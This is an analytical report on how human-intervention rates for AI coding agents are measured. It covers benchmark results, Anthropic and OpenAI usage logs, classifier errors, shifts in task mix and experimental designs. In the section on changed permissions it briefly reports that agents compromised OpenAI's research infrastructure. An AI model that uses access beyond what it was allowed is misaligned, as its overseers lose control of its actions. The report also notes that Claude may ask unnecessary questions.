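The models that asked about more of the gaps solved more tasks. On the software tasks, each of the four models solved less than 10% when it had to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models make plausible guesses when they should ask because they know so much about ordinary programming practice.

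Newer models do far better. On the December 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which covers both kinds of task, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3%, compared with about 24% in April, so the leaderboard's scores aren't fully comparable with the original ones. But the best score on the leaderboard is still about twice that of Opus 4.6. Agents can hardly ever solve these tasks without the missing facts, so the newer models must be getting more of those facts by asking, which means that better agents cause more interventions on this benchmark.

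The results also depend on the agent's instructions, not just the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial harnesses and changed the instructions. When they told Codex, running GPT-5.5, that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. Similar changes raised the share solved by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code.

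Asking is unusually worthwhile in HiL-Bench because the missing information can't be guessed and the simulated colleague answers at once. Real colleagues may be busy or not know the answer, so agents should probably ask fewer questions at work. Without strong instructions to ask, models have differed widely in how often they do. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

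Agents also rarely asked questions in real use. In *SWE-chat*'s sessions, they asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back on their work in nearly half. Some of that pushback came from users who had changed their minds, which no earlier question could have prevented. But if one well-timed question prevents two corrections, the total number of interventions falls even though the agent asks more often.

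## What company logs of coding agents show

Company logs cover more real work than any controlled test can, but nobody holds the tasks or the users constant. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on human intervention from their logs, but they measured different quantities. Both used AI models to interpret much of the logged data.

### Event records and AI classifiers

The simplest way to find interventions is to have the harness record events, such as a new message, a click on "approve" or a press of the Escape key. Engineers call these records telemetry. In its study of Claude Code, Jellyfish Research defined a turn as a sequence of interactions "bounded by human input", so software can find where each turn starts and ends without interpreting any text. Telemetry can show that a user stopped the agent after four minutes, but not whether the agent had made a mistake or the user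 had to leave for a meeting.

Companies use a classifier to estimate how hard a task was, whether it succeeded and why the user stepped in. The classifier is an AI model that reads the transcript and sorts it into categories. Anthropic uses Claude for this. To protect privacy, its researchers see only totals for large groups of users, so they can't check a surprising figure by reading the customer sessions behind it.

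Telemetry can confirm some of a classifier's judgements. In the study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found code changes in the telemetry for more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Corrections are harder to confirm because they don't leave such an obvious trace. For example, "use the other file" might correct the agent's mistake or change the user's own request. Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard. Its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, which could still leave many disagreements.

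### Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025

Interventions per session fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. The doubled success rate, by contrast, covers only tasks at the hardest of four levels of complexity.

These two results may therefore describe mostly different sessions. For example, the overall average would fall from 5.4 to 3.3 if 10% of sessions were at the hardest level and needed 12 interventions each in both months, while the average for the other 90% fell from about 4.7 to 2.3. Staff would get twice as many successes on the hardest tasks for the same amount of help, and at least as many successes on easier tasks for half the help. Both would be improvements, but neither would show that the hardest tasks needed less intervention. Anthropic could settle whether they did by publishing the average number of interventions for each difficulty level.

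The post also leaves out the number of staff and sessions, the spread of the counts, and the success rates behind the doubling. The rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

In Anthropic's earlier internal study, transcripts averaged 4.1 human turns in August 2025. If that count includes the opening instruction, staff sent only about three further messages per transcript. The 5.4 figure would then have to include inputs other than messages, such as approvals and interruptions, unless the two studies used different samples.

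### How Claude Code users supervise the agent

Anthropic's February 2026 post has more detail on Claude Code users in general. It covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have come back from the holidays with more tightly defined work.

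Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that runs subagents (extra agents it starts) in parallel.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns.

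Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures are averages over all sessions at each level of experience, so they don't show whether the interruptions happened in sessions with automatic approval. Comparing interruption rates between sessions with and without automatic approval would test this directly.

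The auto-approval figures also come only from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the post appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, in which case the rise in auto-approval partly reflects which users stayed rather than what they learned. Anthropic gives two further explanations for the rise in interruptions: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Claude Code has since changed that default in the terminal, so a new study might find a different pattern.

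Claude then classified why users interrupted the agent in 500,000 cases and why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
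| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue on their own | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these interruptions are poor evidence that the agent made a mistake. At least 19% came from users who already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. The largest category combines corrections with context that the user had left out, and the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions. Some of the agent's own stops also have little to do with its ability, such as when it needs a password that nobody has given it.

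Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, by contrast, agents asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back in nearly half. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted, since a user who lets the agent finish and then objects has pushed back without interrupting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

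### When a classifier sees people who aren't there

Other companies build their own agents on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 individual tool calls. It used Claude to assess, from the context surrounding each call, how complex the goal was and whether a person was involved.

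It found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Involvement is much broader than intervention, because a call may count when a person is taking part in the conversation but does nothing to change the agent's work.

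When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One cause is that a transcript can contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent. For example, an agent that checks forum posts for abuse reads text written by people, but it may have no human supervisor. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds.

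This error affects the comparison between simple and complex tasks as well as the totals. Let $n$ be the true share of calls with no human involved, and let $d$ be the share of those calls that the classifier recognises. If it almost never misses a person who is there, the share it reports as having no human is

$$o = n \times d$$

The reported shares of unattended calls are 13% for simple tasks and 33% for complex ones. If the classifier detects 80% of unattended calls in both groups, the true shares are about 16% and 41%, and humans are involved in the other 84% and 59%. The gap between simple and complex tasks then grows from 20 percentage points to 25.

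The gap would disappear only if the classifier recognised unattended calls about 2.5 times as often on complex tasks as on simple ones (0.33/0.13). That is a large difference in accuracy, though some difference seems likely. Checking forum posts, for example, is simple work full of human text, so the classifier may wrongly detect people mostly in simple tasks. People are therefore probably less involved in complex tasks, but the 20-point gap is a rough estimate.

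An agent that makes 200 tool calls is a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as one that makes two, so the percentages describe the volume of agent activity rather than the typical deployment. Anthropic also cannot observe what happens after a call. If a customer had an employee review every finished document, the API traffic would not show it. The figures are therefore an upper bound only on human involvement during the agent's work.

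### More work per instruction for expert users

Anthropic's June 2026 study measured who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions, using data from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

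Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed can rank as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

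The raw comparison overstates the effect of expertise. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Most of the raw difference must therefore come from the other factors, such as differences in the kinds of work experts do.

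The finding that experienced users interrupt more of their turns is consistent with agents doing more work per prompt. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and each turn has five actions, while an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns and each has 12 actions. The new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.75 times, so the experienced user interrupts more often per turn but less often per action. This calculation only illustrates how the choice of denominator can reverse a trend, because it treats experience with the product as expertise in the task, and Anthropic measured the two separately.

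The study can't independently show whether experts correct the agent more, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Users who corrected it were therefore more likely to be rated as experts.

Success rates depended heavily on the definition. The strictest, "verified success", required the classifier to judge the session a success and find firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. After adjustment for differences in the work, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. Counting partial success as well raised the novice figure to 77% and the others to 91% or 92%.

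Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those run by novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If these users left early, their sessions would have lowered the intervention average.

Anthropic excluded "headless" sessions, in which a user or program sends Claude a single prompt from the command line with no follow-up. It also excluded use through other companies' code editors and through software kits for building agents. Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity, and people probably intervene least there. The study's figure of about four turns per session therefore likely overstates how often people give Claude Code instructions across all its uses. If a company moved its routine jobs from interactive to headless sessions, that figure could rise while people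 intervened less overall.

### OpenAI's research organisation, January to October 2026

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers most use of coding agents in its research organisation. It uses "researcher" for everyone there, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to judge whether tasks had succeeded. The report doesn't describe the tool further, but the name suggests an AI agent that looks for evidence as well as reading the conversation. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them, and counted only those for which it could find a definite outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups. But over six months, more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group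 involved at least one intervention.

These tasks would take a person between four and eight hours. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that they took agents that long. An agent might finish one in 20 minutes, so the figure doesn't show how long an agent can run before someone steps in.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate would be 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The exclusion may also inflate the share of successes that needed help. A transcript in which a researcher corrects an agent and then thanks it contains good evidence of the outcome, but there may be much less evidence when the agent works alone and the researcher never replies. If so, unaided successes are more likely to be missing from the data. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks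 it excluded as uncertain.

A share of successes also can't show by itself whether agents are becoming more independent. Let $S$ be the share of tasks that succeed and $q$ the share of those successes with at least one intervention. The unaided success rate is

$$U = S(1 - q)$$

If an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks and needs help on 8 of those 20, the share of successes that needed help, $q$, is 40%, and the share of all tasks completed without help, $U$, is 12%. If a better agent succeeds on 60 of the tasks and needs help on 33 of those, $q$ rises to 55%, even though $U$ more than doubles to 27%.

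OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives the unaided rate directly. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large in both groups, at 23 and 22 percentage points, but in October agents still failed or needed a person on 54% of the shorter tasks and 65% of the longer ones. The published rates don't separate these two outcomes, even though an agent that needs one answer before it succeeds is much more useful to a researcher than one that fails after hours of work.

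The September figure can't safely fill this gap, because OpenAI used an updated method in November and the September figure covers earlier months, when agents were weaker. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks did still need help in October, an unaided rate of 35% would imply a total success rate above 70%.

Results also differed greatly between types of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. The September report provides some support for this caution, since it found that agent use had grown notably between January and August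 for some kinds of work, including monitoring runs.

The classifier may also label a task successful when a researcher would not, since work can meet its stated goal and still be poor. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), people OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

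In the September report, OpenAI found that daily posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. This count doesn't depend on a classifier. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams also saw fewer visitors to the office hours in which they helped with experiments, and one stopped holding them. Researchers were apparently getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues. This supports the claim that agents had become more useful, but it doesn't show how often people had to correct them.

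A higher unaided rate also doesn't mean that researchers step in less often over a day. The Rundown AI reports that by October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase. Even if interventions per agent-hour had fallen by 90% over the same period, each researcher would have intervened about 10% more often per day.

### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

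Anthropic's headline figure is the average number of interventions per session, and OpenAI's is the share of tasks that succeed with no intervention. Anthropic's figure changes whenever the amount of help on any task changes, while OpenAI's changes only when a task starts or stops succeeding without intervention.

A company could report progress on either interventions per session or the unaided success rate when the other measure shows none. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, each in its own session. It completes two alone, and people intervene six times on each of the other eight, so the average is 4.8 interventions per session and the unaided success rate is 20%. If those eight tasks later need only three interventions each, the average halves to 2.4, but the unaided rate stays at 20%. If instead the agent completes five tasks alone and the other five need ten interventions each, the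 unaided rate rises to 50%, but the average also rises slightly, to 5.0.

| Group | Period | What the company measured | How it detected this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | August to December 2025 | Average interventions per session | Not stated | 5.4 → 3.3 |
| Claude Code users | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Share of turns that the user interrupts | Session records | 5% for new users, around 9% for experienced ones |
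| Anthropic's API customers | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Share of tool calls with human involvement | Claude's reading of each call | 87% on simple tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| OpenAI researchers | Six months to summer 2026 | Share of successful 4–8 hour tasks with an intervention | Agentic classifier | Over half |
| OpenAI researchers | March to October 2026 | Share of 4–8 hour tasks completed with no intervention | Updated method | 13% → 35% |

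Neither company's published account defines what counts as an intervention in its headline figure. If OpenAI counts approvals, a task that needed even one approval would not qualify as unaided.

Anthropic has since published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude seems to have led that task, but if approvals count as interventions, it did not complete the task without one. Anthropic's 26% is therefore not directly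 comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

All these logs come from companies that build the agents, and most describe software work. Even on Anthropic's API, which businesses use for many purposes, software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. Software developers can test an agent's code by running it, which makes it easier to leave the agent alone and catch mistakes afterwards. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so people may have good reason to keep stepping in even when the agent is just as capable.

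## Why a rate can fall when the agent has not improved

An intervention rate from a company log reflects several changes at once. When Anthropic reported how long Claude Code works between stops, it said it could see only the combined effect of how much independence users allow, how hard their tasks are and how efficient the product is. These factors also affect interventions, and changes in them can lower the rate when the agent is no better, or raise it and hide real progress.

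### Easier tasks

A team's agent might need one intervention on an easy task and eight on a hard one. If half its tasks are easy, the average is 4.5 interventions per task. If the team then starts using the agent for routine chores, so that 80% of its tasks are easy, the average falls by 47% to 2.4, even though the agent needs as much help with each kind of task as before.

Next, the team gets a better agent, which needs 0.5 interventions on an easy task and 6 on a hard one. The team trusts it with more hard tasks, so only 20% of its tasks are now easy. The average rises to 4.9 interventions per task.

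| Period | Interventions, easy task | Interventions, hard task | Share of easy tasks | Average | Average at a fixed 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 8 | 80% | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 6 | 20% | 4.9 | 3.25 |

The plain average suggests that the agent got much better and then much worse. The last column corrects this by giving each kind of task the same weight in every period:

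$$\bar{H}_{\mathrm{fixed}} = \sum_g w_g\,\bar{h}_g$$

Here $\bar{h}_g$ is the average number of interventions on tasks of kind $g$, and $w_g$ is that kind's fixed share. Health statisticians use the same method to compare death rates in countries with young and old populations. Calculated this way, the rate does not change between the first two periods and falls by 28% in the third.

The size of the fall depends on the weights. The average falls by 33% when easy tasks get 80% of the weight and by 26% when they get 20%. It falls in both cases because the agent improved on both easy and hard tasks. If the agent had improved on easy tasks and got worse on hard ones, the average could have risen or fallen depending on the weights.

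Real task mixes are also changing, although it can be hard to tell by how much. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people with personal Codex accounts. The share who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. It reached 25.6%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

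But people who make more requests are more likely to make at least one long one. If 1% of all requests are long, someone who makes 3 requests has a 3% chance of making at least one long request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could account for much of the rise without any change in the task mix. To reweight an intervention rate, an analyst needs the share of tasks that are long, not the share of users who have tried a long task.

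Reweighting also needs enough tasks of each kind in both periods. If nobody gave the old agent eight-hour projects, there is no earlier rate to compare with. If only a few people did, their results could be due to chance. OpenAI omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success rates for this sort of work.

### When an AI model judges the difficulty

AI models estimated both Anthropic's four levels of complexity and the task lengths in the Codex study. Even moderate errors in such estimates can undo most of the benefit of reweighting.

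Suppose a classifier puts one task in five in the wrong group. In the team's first period, the tasks it labels easy average 2.4 interventions and those it labels hard average 6.6. In the second period, when most tasks are easy, half of the tasks labelled hard are actually easy. The averages drop to 1.4 and 4.5. If both periods are reweighted to a 50/50 mix, the overall average still appears to fall from 4.5 to 3.0, although the agent hasn't changed. Reweighting removes only about a quarter of the false improvement. If the classifier is wrong about one task in ten, a little under half of the false improvement remains.

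An analyst who knew the error rates could correct for them, but estimating them requires a sample of tasks with reliable labels. Johnston and colleagues checked a different classifier, which sorts Codex users by the kind of work they do, against the job titles of a small group of OpenAI employees. It classed more than 90% of the engineers as developers. A task's difficulty isn't already on record the way a job title is, so someone has to do the task without the agent to find out how long it takes a person.

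The difficulty labels can also depend on how well the agent does. A classifier that reads the whole transcript may label a task hard because the agent struggled with it for a long time. Suppose three tasks need 1, 5 and 9 interventions. The classifier labels the first easy and the other two hard, so the group averages are 1 and 7. A better agent needs only 3 interventions on the middle task, so the classifier now labels it easy, and the averages become 2 and 9. Both averages rise, although the only change in the agent's performance is that one task needs less help. With the original weights, the reweighted average rises from 5 to 6.7, while the true average falls from 5 to 4.3.

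To avoid this, the analyst can show the classifier only the opening instruction and the project files, and use the same version of the classifier for both periods. The labels will then be less accurate, because an instruction such as "fix the failing tests" gives little idea of how hard the job is.

### New users and changed permissions

Fast growth in the number of users can raise an intervention rate even while each user needs less help. Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January, and Johnston and colleagues found that growth was fastest outside software development.

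The average number of interventions per run can fall because users gain experience, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a product has 100 users, of whom 80 are experienced and intervene twice per run, and 20 are new and intervene four times. If everyone makes the same number of runs, the average is 2.4. Six months later, the original 100 users are all experienced and 400 new users have joined. The average is now 3.6, although nobody intervenes more than before. If growth then stops and the newcomers become experienced, the average falls to 2.

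Newcomers have less effect on a rate for a company's own staff, but learning has more. People find out which jobs the agent does well and what to tell it in advance, which can lower the rate. Experience can also raise it. Claude Code users, for example, interrupt a larger share of turns as they gain experience. One solution is to compare users at the same stage, such as those in their fiftieth session in March and in October. The two groups may still differ, because early adopters tend to be keener than people who join later.

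If a count of interventions includes approvals, loosening an agent's permissions lowers the count and tightening them raises it. OpenAI's figures cover a period in which the rules became tighter. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs the software environments for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. If agents had to ask for access more often afterwards, fewer tasks would count as completed without intervention, and the rise in OpenAI's unaided success rate between March and October would understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI doesn't report how much the restrictions affected everyday coding tasks, so the effect may be small.

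Counting approvals separately removes most, but not all, of this problem. A user who no longer approves each step may notice a mistake only after the agent has made it, so an intervention that would have counted as a refused request counts as a correction instead.

### Help from the harness, before the run and after it

Engineers can reduce the need for human help by changing the harness. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic describes a harness that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and sends the generator a list of faults.

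The engineer who built the three-agent harness gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program to design simple video games, once with the model working alone and once with it in the harness. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games didn't work because the characters ignored key presses. With the harness's program, the engineer could move his character and play, though he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The harness cost over 20 times as much to run.

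This is a better agent for a customer who pays for the whole system, but it doesn't show that models are improving, because the model was the same. A count that stops when the run ends would also miss the difference between the two versions. Both would score zero interventions, although someone would have had to repair the first before anyone could play a game. Similarly, if a user used to make four corrections during a run and now makes the same four when she reviews the result, that count falls from four to zero.

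People can also give help before the run instead of during it. Among Codex users, 26.6% use skills, which are reusable instructions for complex workflows that people can share. If a skill contains a project's naming rules, its users don't have to correct the names in every run, so the intervention rate falls even though the model and harness are the same. This is progress for the team, and it resembles the one-time fixes in the *MatHarness* study. But the lower rate is misleading when a company compares a group that has good instructions with one that doesn't and credits the difference to the model.

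Conversely, the user's work can decrease while the intervention rate stays the same. An earlier harness required the user to write a detailed specification, which Anthropic's planner now writes. This may save the user an hour, but writing the specification never counted as an intervention.

### Shorter sessions

The number of interventions per session depends on how often people start a new session. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises users to clear the conversation between tasks, so that the model doesn't process irrelevant text. If a developer does three tasks in one session and makes two corrections on each, she makes six corrections per session. If she follows the advice, each task becomes its own session, with two corrections. Her rate falls by two thirds, although each task needs as much help as before.

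Part of such a fall could be genuine. According to Anthropic, a model's performance worsens as the conversation gets longer, and it may forget earlier instructions, so starting a new session could prevent some mistakes. The analyst can check this by measuring interventions per task, which fall only if the developer makes fewer corrections in total. This requires linking all the sessions that belong to one task, which is difficult if the user never gave the task a name or number.

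### Abandoned runs and customer-service chatbots

Companies that use chatbots for customer service have had this problem for years. They usually measure the containment rate, which *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) defines as the portion of conversations that the chatbot does not hand over to a human agent "for quality reasons". This is one minus an intervention rate, so when customers give up, the containment rate rises and the intervention rate falls, even if the chatbot has not improved.

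Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves the problems of 600 and transfers 250 to a person, and the other 150 close the chat in frustration. The containment rate, the share of customers who are not transferred, is 75%. The company then hides the button for reaching a person. Of the next 1,000 customers, 100 reach a person and 300 give up. Containment rises to 90% and the intervention rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the chatbot still solves 600 problems and twice as many customers leave without a solution.

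Ada, which sells AI customer-service software, calls containment "deeply misleading" in such cases. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* recommends checking whether the customer went on to contact an employee or dropped the matter, and whether the chatbot misunderstood the question. Both companies sell products that offer other measures, so they have a reason to criticise containment, but their criticism is arithmetically correct.

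The distortion can grow over time. In a survey by the research and consulting firm Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the rest phone instead, the chatbot loses the customers it served worst, who probably have harder problems. Its containment rate then improves because the remaining tasks are easier. Gartner advises companies to give customers a visible way to reach a person and warns against turning chatbots into "containment traps".

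Chatbots can also raise containment by asking customers to clarify what they mean, as *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* notes. This often helps, but it shifts work from the company's employees to its customers, and the containment rate counts only the employees' work.

Other measures can show whether an agent serves customers well. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a new customer-support agent's automation rate, customer satisfaction and expert judgements of its work. In a test against an existing system, experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% in the control group. The new agent's critical-error rate was 0.7%, and its automation rate was 80.8%. After the company deployed the agent more widely, the weekly average automation rate ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%, while satisfaction stayed almost constant.

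The lower error rate is good evidence of a better agent because it comes from a side-by-side comparison. The later rise in automation is weaker evidence because the customers or their questions may have changed between the test and the wider deployment.

Users sometimes abandon a coding agent's run, and the intervention rate then depends on how the company counts that run. A developer might make two corrections, give up, and start again with a clearer instruction, which the agent completes without help. If the company counts both runs, the average is one intervention per run. If it deletes the abandoned run, the average falls to zero. If it treats both runs as attempts at the same task, the count is two interventions for that task, which best describes what the developer had to do.

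Counting interventions only on successful tasks, as HITL load does, lets an agent score better by failing the hardest ones. It can also make a better agent look worse. Suppose an agent completes 50 easy tasks with one intervention each and fails 50 hard ones, for an average of one intervention per success. Its successor needs half as many interventions on the easy tasks and also completes 30 of the hard ones with six each. The average rises to 2.6, entirely because of the tasks that the old agent could not do.

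### Testing old and new agents on the same tasks

The simplest way to look for the effect of a new model is to check whether the rate changes suddenly when the model is released. Anthropic applied this reasoning to the longest turns in Claude Code, whose length grew steadily, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause, and suggested that users were also gaining trust, choosing more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a new model's effect will also look gradual if users switch to it gradually or take weeks to discover what it can do.

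A frozen task set gives a clearer answer because the task mix stays the same for each new agent. *ResearchGym* (2026) is a frozen set of AI research projects that agents can run, each with an objective score. Its results for a GPT-5 agent combine three runs and include bootstrapped 95% intervals. It was built partly because earlier systems looked impressive on selected examples but did worse under systematic testing.

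*ResearchGym* measures the quality of the agents' work, so a researcher who wanted an intervention rate would have to add people to supervise the agents. Supervising two agents on 50 one-hour tasks takes 100 hours, and nobody should supervise the same task twice, because the second agent would benefit from what the person learned while supervising the first. Simulated users would reduce this work but tend to be too cooperative. After a few years, the tasks may also no longer resemble what people ask agents to do, and their solutions may be in newer models' training data.

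### Assigning models to incoming tasks at random

A company can avoid an outdated task set by running the experiment on its daily work. Each time a user submits a task, software picks the old or the new model at random. Over enough tasks, both models get the same mix of difficulty, users, permission settings and other factors that nobody has thought to measure.

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes such an experiment at the software company Funnel. Its data-analysis agent assigned each new task to either GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8, and kept that model for all the follow-up work. GLM took 7.8 seconds per call, compared with 18.1 for Opus. But it made 19 tool calls per task on average, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. In one run, GLM repeated the same successful database query 254 times.

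Catovic did not report interventions, but the same design would work for them. The main cost is the number of tasks required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks for each model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of interventions per task. If $\sigma$ is 4 and the new model saves half an intervention per task, the company needs about 1,000 tasks for each model. It needs more if a few people submit most of them.

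The experiment also requires the company to keep giving some users the weaker model. Those users may recognise it and watch it more closely, or abandon the task and resubmit it, hoping to get the other model. A bad experience with one model can lead someone to write more careful instructions for both. Assigning each user to one model for the whole experiment would reduce this spillover, but the company would need many more users.

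### Separating the model from the harness

A company can use random assignment to learn which model does better in its current harness, but that harness may suit one model more than another. GLM's worst behaviour at Funnel had causes outside the model. In one case, a tool showed only the first 20 rows of a result, and GLM kept repeating the query to get the rest. Some saved instructions also referred to database tables that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these faults.

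Keeping the harness fixed can also put a newer model at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so engineers added resets that cleared the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became "dead weight". A test of both models in that harness would show the older one at its best while giving the newer one resets it didn't need.

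A fuller design tests both models in both harnesses. These invented figures give the interventions per run:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| New model | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Upgrading both the model and the harness reduces interventions by three per run. The new model reduces them by 1.0 in the old harness and by 2.5 in the new one, so it accounts for between a third and five sixths of the improvement. No single figure is correct, because the two upgrades together reduce interventions by more than the sum of their separate effects.

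When a harness has more than one change, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The engineer behind Anthropic's three-agent harness first removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could work for over two hours without the separate stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. The evaluator was now unnecessary on tasks that the model did well alone, but it still found missing features on harder ones. These are one person's judgements of a few applications, so they are useful guidance for engineers but don't measure each part's effect.

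### Withholding help and replaying runs

A fall in interventions is hardest to interpret when people used to give help that the agent didn't need. Researchers can measure how much the help matters by withholding it in a random share of runs. *HAS-Bench* makes a similar comparison by testing agents with and without a human participant.

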